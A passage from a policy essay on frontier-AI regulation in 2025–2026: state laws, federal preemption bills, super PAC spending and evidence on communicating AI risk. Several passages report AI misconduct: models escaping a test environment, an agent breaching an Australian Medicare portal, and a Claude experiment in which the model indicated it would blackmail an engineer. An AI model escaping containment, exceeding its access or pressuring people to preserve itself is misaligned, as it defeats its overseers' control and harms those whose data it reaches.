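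That month Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a way for the state to recognise independent verification organisations that can assess AI models for risk, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes California as the third state with a law of this kind, after Connecticut and Virginia. These laws do not require frontier developers to let the organisations or auditors inspect their systems.

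Newsom took up that question in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September. He gave state agencies until 16 November to advise him on four changes to the law:

1. placing independent verification organisations inside the laboratories of large developers, to carry out regular audits;
2. having them verify the safety documents that companies already file;
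3. requiring a kill switch for frontier models, with continuing checks that it works;
4. widening the definition of a reportable incident to include loss of control, such as the recent attacks.

SB 1047 contained versions of most of these. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the recommendations, which came out on 18 November and go further than SB 1047. The state would set minimum safety standards for all AI companies, and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training and use. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, whereas SB 1047 would only have made companies build a shutdown switch. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

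These are still proposals. Newsom leaves office in January, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

Kuang attributes Newsom's change of mind to growing public alarm. Newsom is also a likely presidential candidate in 2028, and he contrasted his order with President Trump's inaction. The attacks and the public warnings came so close together that we cannot separate their effects. But warnings alone had not persuaded him to accept a kill switch in 2024, and the idea was ready for him to use in 2026 because advocates had already got it through the legislature once. Kingdon's account of policy windows would lead us to expect this.

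So far, weak AI laws have not used up the demand for strong ones, a risk illustrated earlier by the battery law example. Illinois added audits less than a year after Newsom signed SB 53, and California began considering much stricter rules a few months later. Without new incidents to respond to, a legislature might well have considered the problem solved.

### Whether the companies captured the laws

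In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described his fear of AI. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, that the company preferred a national standard, and that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

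Amodei was right about the law's main duties, but a smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold must still publish a short report about the model, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

Anthropic was also far from the only company with a view.

| Law | Anthropic | OpenAI | Other companies and trade groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed | Meta and Google opposed |
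| SB 53 | Supported | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead | Some trade groups opposed outright, others unless Wiener amended it |
| RAISE, as signed | Supported, while asking for a federal law | Supported, while asking for a federal law | Trade groups had lobbied against it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Supported | Supported | Most of the technology lobby opposed |

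Meta was one of the opponents of SB 1047. In a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Meta executive warned that the bill would endanger the open-source models that start-ups depend on, and would "rely on standards that do not exist".

Advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047, and Anthropic spent part of 2024 asking Wiener to weaken it. He accepted several of its suggestions, including limits on the attorney general's power to sue a company before any harm had occurred. This is the clearest case of Anthropic shaping a bill's text, and the changes made the bill less strict for every company it covered, including Anthropic's rivals. The record does not support the claim that Anthropic was mainly responsible for the state laws.

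The September 2025 changes to SB 53 are a better candidate for capture, and they meet Carpenter and Moss's test fairly well. The working group had recommended independent evaluation, which is a reasonable standard of the public interest, and removing the audits moved the law away from that standard and towards what the industry wanted. The committee stated that Wiener made the changes to satisfy opponents, which is unusually direct evidence of the industry's role.

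But not every concession hurt the public. Keeping companies' internal risk assessments confidential, for example, may stop hackers from learning about weaknesses. Wiener also refused some requests. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still wanted companies to have 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, but the final law doesn't include that grace period.

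The hardest question is whether the public would otherwise have had a stronger law. Newsom had vetoed the previous bill, so he might have vetoed SB 53 if the audits had stayed in, leaving the public with no law. Illinois passed an audit requirement almost without opposition nine months later, which suggests that audits were not politically impossible. But Illinois had the support of OpenAI and Anthropic, and its economy depends much less on AI companies than California's does. Since the public still gained from SB 53, the evidence points to weak capture at most, and by the industry as a whole rather than the one company that Sacks accused.

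The size threshold is also poor evidence for his theory. A company that wanted to keep out newcomers would want the rules to cover new companies, but SB 53 spares small companies its most demanding duties. Business groups objected to the threshold, arguing that small developers can build dangerous models too, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek. The working group had given the same warning, so the business groups had a point, but a bill that covered start-ups would have been harder to pass.

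The threshold could still favour the largest companies over medium-sized ones. If compliance costs every large developer $5 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01 percent of it on compliance, while a growing challenger with $500 million would spend a more noticeable 1 percent. Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight* raises the same worry about audits. But $5 million is small next to the $100 million training cost that SB 1047 used as its threshold, so it is unlikely to decide who can compete at the frontier.

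Anthropic may also have gained a competitive advantage from SB 53. It told legislators that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed, and that without a law they would face growing pressure to cut back on safety to compete. Brookings agrees that much of the law codifies what the major companies already claim to do. Anthropic would therefore spend little to comply, while a large rival that had been less careful would have to catch up. This is the kind of motive Yandle described. Such a motive harms the public only if the required practices are useless or crowd out better ones.

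Capture may be a more serious risk when California writes its own safety standards and needs experts to help. Cuéllar, who helped lead the working group, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised the team behind *Trust but Verify*, has gone to OpenAI. One of that report's writers moved to the state office that receives the incident reports. These moves don't show that their earlier work favoured anybody, but they do mean that the state will often have to choose between advisers with ties to the industry and advisers who know less about the models.

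## Opposition to AI regulation: whether safety advocacy provoked it

In 2023 the federal government seemed ready to write its own rules for AI. Later, while three states were passing laws on frontier AI, it was trying to stop states from regulating AI at all. Some opponents of regulation reacted directly to the safety campaigns' warnings, but the warnings are not the best explanation for the main decisions of 2025. A critic of the campaigns could argue otherwise, on the grounds that the warnings frightened the industry into organising and so caused the reversal.

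### The high point of 2023 and the retreat

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety published its statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that the government should license the most capable models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes safety as a leading concern of policymakers and developers around the world that year. In October President Biden signed an executive order that made developers of the largest models share their safety test results with the government. A few days later Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety.

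President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI on the day he took office in January 2025. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. He also warned that large companies asking for safety rules might want them for their own benefit.

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which Republicans had put into a budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz tried to save it in the Senate by tying it to federal broadband money. A compromise that would have cut it to five years collapsed, and on 1 July senators voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill. The margin overstates the opposition, since Cruz voted for removal once he had lost. Many of the objections had little to do with frontier AI. State officials in both parties defended their right to legislate, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of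 Tennessee wanted to protect children and musicians.

Trump tried again in December with an executive order directing his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them, according to Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month.

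### Delays in Europe and Britain

The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in 2021, well before the open letters, and it became law in 2024. In November 2025 the Commission asked to postpone the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of these rules were due to apply in August 2026, and the proposal would have allowed a delay until December 2027. The Commission said the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. European companies had also lobbied for a delay, and officials worried about falling behind the United States and China.

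The Commission did not propose postponing the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which had already started to apply in August 2025 and are closest to what safety advocates wanted. If anger at the advocates had caused the delay, these rules would have been the obvious target.

Before the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. It won, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill. British newspapers reported in February 2025 that ministers were holding the bill back to stay in step with the Trump administration. This suggests that the American election caused the delay, since the same politicians had already heard safety advocates' warnings when they made the promise.

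### What the opponents were reacting to

The best evidence that advocacy provoked opposition comes from Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In June 2023, a week after the extinction statement, he published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. It applied Yandle's theory to AI, casting the people who sincerely feared the technology as Baptists and the executives who stood to profit from regulation as bootleggers. Biden had not yet signed his order, and nobody had introduced SB 1047, so Andreessen was reacting to the warnings.

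Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz later gave $25 million each to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that opposes state regulation of AI. When it launched in August 2025, its leaders said a large movement was trying to slow AI down and that they meant to counter it. So, at least by the network's own account, some of its money was a response to the advocates.

But the money came two years after the essay. By then New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act and the Senate had rejected the moratorium, and the opponents argued mostly about laws. Gage (2026) writes in *The AI Factions* that the network believes AI will bring abundance, regulation protects incumbents and helps China, and a single federal law should override state laws. An advertisement the network ran against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, objected to a patchwork of state rules (Michigan Public, *An AI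 proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026).

Advocates helped pass some of those state laws, so they were partly responsible for the opposition. But that doesn't mean loud campaigning provoked it, since companies also fight costly bills that nobody has campaigned for.

Most state AI laws also did not concern frontier safety. Legislators were writing rules on faked videos, hiring software and chatbots for children, and companies would have wanted relief from these rules even if nobody had warned about extinction. Trump's December order singled out only one state law, Colorado's, which concerns discrimination by automated systems.

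The change of president explains the repeal of Biden's AI order better than the safety campaigns do. The 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal, complaining that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Trump then revoked it in a document that cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, most of them on unrelated subjects. Competition with China gave opponents another reason to resist regulation, independent of safety advocacy, especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and cheap model the day Trump revoked the order.

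The cryptocurrency industry built a super PAC called Fairshake to defeat candidates who wanted to regulate it, even though no comparable group of scientists had warned that its product might kill everyone. Fairshake put about $200 million into the 2024 elections, according to an article on AI campaign spending reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the AI super PACs as copies of this model. This suggests that a wealthy industry facing the threat of regulation will organise whether or not the warnings about it are dramatic. But crypto also had critics, including people who had lost their savings, so the comparison does not show what an industry would do if nobody complained about it.

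The backlash against AI regulation came from investors, some companies and the politicians who agreed with them, not from the public. In a survey of likely voters in May 2025, while the House was passing the moratorium, more than 70 percent wanted state and federal regulators to have a role in AI policy.

Safety advocates probably gave the opposition to AI regulation a target, and may have led some of its funders to give money earlier. It is hard to find a major decision of 2025 that would have gone the other way without the advocates.

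### The federal bills of 2026

In 2026 the argument in Congress moved from whether to regulate frontier AI to whether federal rules should replace state ones.

| Proposal | Main requirements | Effect on state laws | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June | Large developers publish safety frameworks | Blocks laws on the development of AI models for three years | Discussion draft |
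| FRONTIER Act, July | Frameworks that meet federal minimums, yearly audits, emergency orders | Blocks state duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | In committee |
| Senate draft, September | Duty of care; government may block a release | Overrides state AI laws | Under negotiation, with no published text that month |
| SAFE AI Act, November | Frameworks, incident reports, emergency powers | States may go further | Outline only |

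Congress has enacted none of these. The only new federal measure among the year's early steps was an executive order Trump signed around the start of June. It set up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the June draft two days after news of that order. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and carry penalties of up to $1 million a day. A document from Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

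Safety groups attacked it at once. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the current minimum for state laws into a federal maximum. His group had already started running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Conservatives objected too. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

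Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced the part on frontier AI as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls that fast for Congress on any subject. The new version blocked fewer kinds of state law. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, had criticised the first draft and now called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far. Capitol Releases reproduces her statement from material that accompanied the bill, so it is unlikely to represent the harshest critics. Still, the sponsors responded to the campaigners' loud attacks on the draft by moving towards their position. Roy and other opponents of preemption may deserve part of the credit.

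The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of duties:

1. Any developer that has started training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents.
2. Developers with over $50 million in revenue that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years must follow a published safety framework and undergo a yearly audit.
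3. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending must also hire a licensed verification organisation to assess their precautions continuously.

The bill is stricter than the state laws it would replace. A federal official would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, whereas California's SB 53 sets none. A 30-day violation could cost a company $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California. The commerce secretary could also suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a final one.

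However, the standard for verification could allow gambles that many people would refuse, because a company's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a company expects benefits worth $500 billion and there is a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion, the expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. The company also chooses and hires the organisation that makes this judgment. Congress would receive a yearly report on whether these organisations were independent of the industry, which suggests that the sponsors saw this conflict of interest.

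As written, the FRONTIER Act would not use preemption to weaken regulation. The danger for advocates is that Congress might keep the preemption clause but drop the audits, as California dropped them from SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation has said that preemption should cover only the functions the federal law takes over, and should not shield companies from lawsuits under other state laws. According to its summary, the bill partly meets that condition by preserving state laws of general application and laws that protect minors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that, as of its last recorded action, the bill was in committee, where the House sent it on 23 July.

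*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that senators were drafting a duty of care for AI developers and a power to stop the release of unsafe models. SB 1047 had contained close equivalents of both. One of the three negotiators was Cruz, who had fought for the moratorium on state laws a year earlier. The report relied on unnamed aides and a lobbyist, and the senators had not settled how much power the government would hold or who would run the safety tests. Even so, Cruz's role in the talks suggests that the backlash had not ended debate over regulation.

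The newest proposal would not override the states. On 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy outlined a SAFE AI Act. Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy said it would leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The sponsors were still collecting comments on the text.

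### The super PACs and the midterms

The Brennan Center reported in 2025 that Leading the Future's organisers expected to raise $100 million from AI executives and investors. Its donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as well as Andreessen and Horowitz. A network called Public First launched a few months later to counter it, so in this case opposition to regulation provoked more advocacy. Anthropic's chief executive gave $1 million to Public First's side. Anthropic itself gave $40 million to an associated non-profit, though Sledge reports that the company barred the use of its money for elections.

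By 6 November 2026, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million, according to Gage. Groups that favoured regulation outspent the industry's side this time, by $44.4 million to $27.9 million, partly because some of the AI industry funded them. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker that puts the total at $79 million.

The most expensive fight was in June, in the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent about $8 million attacking Bores. Fortune (2026) puts the spending in his favour at $19 million, including money from Public First and its allies. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who then promised to pursue the same AI rules. An ally of Bores told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks. The attacks, the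 spending in his favour, or both may have made him better known.

Both networks did very well in the primaries overall. By one count in the article that the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu reposted, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had already won. But these rates mean little if a network mostly backs favourites. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, which won all 74 races in which its candidate was the likely winner but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

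In the general election, Leading the Future was on the losing side in all three competitive races it entered, including a Senate race in South Carolina on which it had spent $4.8 million. The Democrats backed by Public First won, and most of the Republicans it backed lost. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, was among the winners and will go to Congress. Two other groups, which want AI industry money to hurt the politicians who accept it, opposed 11 candidates between them, counting Jon Husted of Ohio twice, and all of them lost.

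These results are weaker evidence of support for regulation than they appear, because party predicted them better than network backing did. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Gage names 12 general election candidates whom one of the two networks backed, not counting Wiener, whose San Francisco seat was safe for his party, or those in Leading the Future's safe seats. Predicting that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose gives the right result for 11 of them, while predicting that Public First's candidates would win and Leading the Future's would lose gives the right result for only seven. In one Florida district, the Democrat backed by the industry network won and the Republican backed by the safety network lost.

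Anger about data centres also makes it harder to judge what voters think of AI regulation. Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but people who object to one are often worried about electricity bills, water or noise, and may have no view on frontier models. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored members of Congress from 1 for AI sceptics to 5 for AI boosters. The parties were close on safety and on regulation, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Newsweek also found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then were boosters. That would be evidence that supporting AI hurt them only if boosters were less common among the Republicans who kept their seats.

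Polls differ on how much this mattered to voters. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes a Republican pollster who found that AI drove the votes of only 1 percent. The two findings are compatible, because a voter can consider AI important and still care most about prices. Neither poll separates the fear of losing control of AI from the fear of higher bills.

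Campaign advertising suggests that household bills mattered more than safety warnings. The Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which candidates or their allies ran advertisements on holding technology companies accountable, compared with two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. The most common themes were the cost of living and corruption, while the dangers of AI appeared less often. The group campaigns against large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using this message, so it has reason to stress the message's success.

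Public warnings may have contributed indirectly. Mills reports that Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, linked voters' frustration to a long-standing distrust of large technology companies, and that AI executives' public warnings about lost jobs and other risks had reinforced anxieties about the technology's possible effects. If so, the warnings encouraged a backlash against AI rather than against regulation.

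### Whether the incidents changed minds

AI systems also started causing trouble that politicians could point to. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment. Within days Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down their most advanced models. The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a dangerous system (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

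Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, cited the same escape as a reason for the bill in a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But the escape cannot be why she and her colleagues wrote the bill, because most of the bill's content had been public since early June. All three state legislatures had also passed their frontier laws by then, so the incidents came too late to explain those laws. The incidents better explain the later proposals, which focused more on stopping a model that had become dangerous.

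In June an OpenAI agent had also breached an Australian government portal that held data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". In December 2025 his government had chosen to rely on existing laws instead of the mandatory AI rules it had once proposed. It had already heard the international warnings for years when it made that choice, so the breach probably did more than the warnings to change its tone.

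American politicians faced warnings and incidents at the same time, and Beyer cited both as reasons for the SAFE AI outline. The incidents would also have been easier to dismiss as ordinary software failures if researchers had not spent years describing how an AI system might escape its developer's control.

Trump responded inconsistently to the warnings and incidents. On 14 September, two months after OpenAI's disclosure, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Three weeks later he announced a government task force on superintelligence. In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November, the day the SAFE AI sponsors released their outline, he told foreign leaders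 that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Any of the bills in Congress would need either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

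## What the evidence implies for how alignment researchers speak in public

Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and some of them think failure could kill everyone. They can say so plainly, talk first about harms AI already causes, or publish their results and leave policy to others. They can also back a particular bill, call for a pause in AI development, or advise officials privately. A researcher can combine several approaches, but supporters of one often think another wastes time or does damage.

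### The case for each approach

If researchers talk plainly about extinction, officials at least hear what the researchers fear. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" were not constructive and urged people to discuss present dangers. *Big bang, low bar* criticises the editorial on the principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Warnings about extinction can also persuade legislators. ControlAI, a British campaign group, used them to get more than a hundred parliamentarians to back AI safety measures in public, although that is a long way from passing a law.

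Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, recommend leading with present harms. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike any they have experienced. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction statement and the first AI safety summit in 2023, then rose in August 2025 after news reports about suicides linked to chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that people worried about jobs or children will demand rules that also reduce the larger risks.

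This may not work, since a law on chatbots for children need not require anyone to test whether a model can escape its developer's control. Laws written during a scandal can also be crude. Vykhrest (2025), in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, gives the example of NetzDG, a German law against illegal online speech that she considers far too blunt.

Researchers who publish findings without recommending a policy leave legislators free to use them for different purposes. A California committee's analysis of SB 53 included the experiment in which a Claude model indicated that it would blackmail an engineer. Vykhrest wants companies to publish detailed safety tests, including the failures, because the public will probably find out anyway and will trust a company more if it disclosed the problem itself. But a researcher who publishes only the findings lets others, including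 companies that would prefer to do nothing, decide what they imply.

Advocates of backing a named bill think the field already knows enough to support basic measures, such as making developers get a second opinion from an auditor, insurer or regulator before they release an expensive model. They argue that more research will not change the companies' incentives, and that a finished bill will be ready if a crisis comes. Some also advise researchers to insist on sponsors from both parties, because Republicans turned against measures they associated with President Biden.

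*AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, which the AI policy writer Anton Leicht wrote after Vice President Vance's speech in Paris, warned the safety movement against politically "poisoned wins". Leicht thought state laws were unlikely to affect how advanced AI turns out, and that opponents would blame the movement for every badly written clause. His advice to stay out of state legislatures looks worse now, because three states have passed frontier laws and a bill in Congress builds on them. But his warning is still a good reason not to endorse a broad bill that happens to contain some safety language.

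The campaign group PauseAI wants to halt development of the most advanced systems. Felix De Simone, its American organising director, told Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that a pause is broadly popular and that the group's job is to turn that support into action. Leicht fears that a mass movement would adopt simplistic proposals and tie serious organisations to protesters whom officials regard as cranks.

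The movement is still small. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that about 1,000 people came to a PauseAI rally on 21 November 2026. PauseAI's British leader takes hope from the campaign against slavery, but that campaign took twenty years to end the slave trade and about thirty more to end slavery, which is longer than researchers who expect a catastrophe within a few years think they have.

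Private advice has the best record of quick results. Leicht credits experts' meetings with the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, for Britain's AI safety institute and the 2023 summit. He thinks the meetings worked because politicians knew they did not understand AI and wanted a neutral expert to explain it. By 2025 many believed they understood it, and their aides could look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047. Transformer adds that the results of insider work have been fragile. When President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, no large group of voters was ready to defend it.

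### What experiments on messages have found

The best experiments on AI warnings tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, mostly American and some British. Participants were randomly assigned to read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, or to a control group that read none.

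The existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no drop in the third experiment, which was larger. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

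Extinction warnings do not seem to make individuals care less about bias or misinformation. Critics also worry that journalists, funders and legislators have limited time and will spend it on the wrong problem. That could happen even if nobody's opinions changed, and an experiment with headlines can't test it.

Messages about extinction do badly when people choose between messages. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Respondents saw four messages at a time over 15 rounds and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Of the six themes, extinction ranked last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

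A ranking does not show whether the lowest-ranked message works. If three messages would persuade 12, 10 and 8 percent of readers to write to their representative, everybody might rank the last one lowest even though it works. The respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, and the focus groups give a reason to doubt those predictions. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, often because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

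Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* set out plans for experiments with randomly assigned messages in Britain and the United States. In the British trial of 3,467 adults, the organisation scored each harm by how willing people were to act after reading about it. Environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58 and extinction 14, the lowest score. More than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. Jobs came first in Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking, but might not have if they had tested an environmental message.

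How researchers describe a danger matters, as well as which danger they choose. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about AI risk. Every story raised concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than statistical ones did.

The risk of extinction may also be easier to explain in a long talk than in a short statement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. The median estimate of the risk from advanced AI, if nobody impeded its development, rose from 50 to 70 percent, and people who knew least about the subject changed their minds most. But the audience had chosen to attend, half of them already put the risk at 50 percent or more, and the survey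 had no comparison group, so the result is weak evidence of how the general public would react.

All these studies measured opinions, intentions or, at most, signatures. Evidence about what legislators do is much scarcer, and the closest example comes from climate campaigning. CAST's *How the People's Emergency Briefing turns environmental concern into civic action* (2026) examined local screenings of a British film about climate and nature. Each earlier screening in a constituency was associated with 17 percent higher odds that its member of Parliament would sign the campaign's call in a given week. After five screenings the odds were roughly double, so a 2 percent chance of signing that week with no earlier screenings would correspond to about a 4 percent chance after five.

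But campaigners probably held more screenings in places where people already cared, and signing a call is much easier than voting for a costly law. AI campaigners could get better evidence by choosing constituencies at random for their briefings and recording which members sponsor a bill.

### Whether radical campaigners help moderate ones

Some moderate advocates worry that louder groups will discredit them, while others hope to look reasonable by comparison. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank.

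*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments, with 2,772 people, that tested both possibilities. Participants read about one activist group and then about a moderate one. The researchers varied the first group's aims and tactics separately and kept the moderate group the same for everyone. In the animal rights version, the radical tactics included blocking traffic, dousing streets in blood and sometimes advocating violence.

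Radical tactics by one group increased support for a moderate group. In the climate experiment, average support for the moderate group was 73.2 when the other group used radical tactics and 69.3 when it used moderate ones, a small difference of about 14 percent of a standard deviation. The group using radical tactics lost support.

Radical aims did not have the same effect. In the animal rights experiment, support for the moderates was about the same whether the first group wanted better farms or an end to all use of animals. PauseAI has a radical aim but forbids its members to break the law, so the experiment gives little evidence that a polite campaign for a pause makes moderate groups more popular, and no evidence that it hurts them.

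*The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two smaller experiments, with 485 and 455 people. A radical flank increased support for the moderates in the first experiment and reduced support for the radicals in the second. Neither found that the radicals reduced support for the moderates.

Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a trial of real news coverage that suggests something similar. In the trial, 2,573 British adults each read one of 100 articles about disruptive environmental protests. They were more likely to mention the environment as an important issue than 649 people who read no article.

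These results are not a good argument for AI researchers to block roads. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments in which extreme protest made people identify less with the movement, so a researcher who joined such a protest would probably lose support. Simpson and colleagues also acknowledge that their design favoured a contrast between the groups, because participants read about them one after the other. Opponents of a real movement would try to make the public see its factions as one group, and violence in the name of AI safety would give them an easy way to do that.

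### Whether advocacy costs scientists trust

Many scientists avoid policy because they expect advocacy to damage their credibility. Kotcher and colleagues tested this in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017) by showing 1,235 Americans a post by an invented climate scientist. In some versions he only described a finding, and in others he went further, for example by endorsing a particular policy. People trusted him about equally when he reported results and when he called for limits on emissions from coal plants. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations. This suggests that a scientist's credibility depends more on which policy they support than on whether they advocate at all.

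Supporting a political party is riskier. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), Zhang told some Americans that *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted the journal much less. Neither experiment concerned AI. Alignment researchers may lose the public's trust more easily, because the public knows less about their field and many of them work for the companies they warn about.

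Scientists can also lose credibility by disagreeing in public. A reader's comment under Leicht's essay quotes a history of the American debate over banning nuclear tests. Scientists who supported a ban relied on their expertise, but equally qualified scientists questioned whether it was feasible, and the dispute weakened the public's view of scientists as objective experts. Alignment researchers also disagree about the size of the risk. They risk less credibility if they explain which claims are measurements and which are guesses, because the public then has less reason to doubt the measurements when another expert guesses differently.

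### Why majority support has not become law

Polls regularly find that most people want AI regulated. *UK Compass*, based on a 2026 survey of 2,774 British adults, reports overwhelming support for more active regulation and argues that views on AI increasingly influence how people vote. Yet politicians can safely ignore an opinion that doesn't change anyone's vote. Leicht observed that AI safety polls well on its own but disappears when people have to rank it against other issues. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as an important problem.

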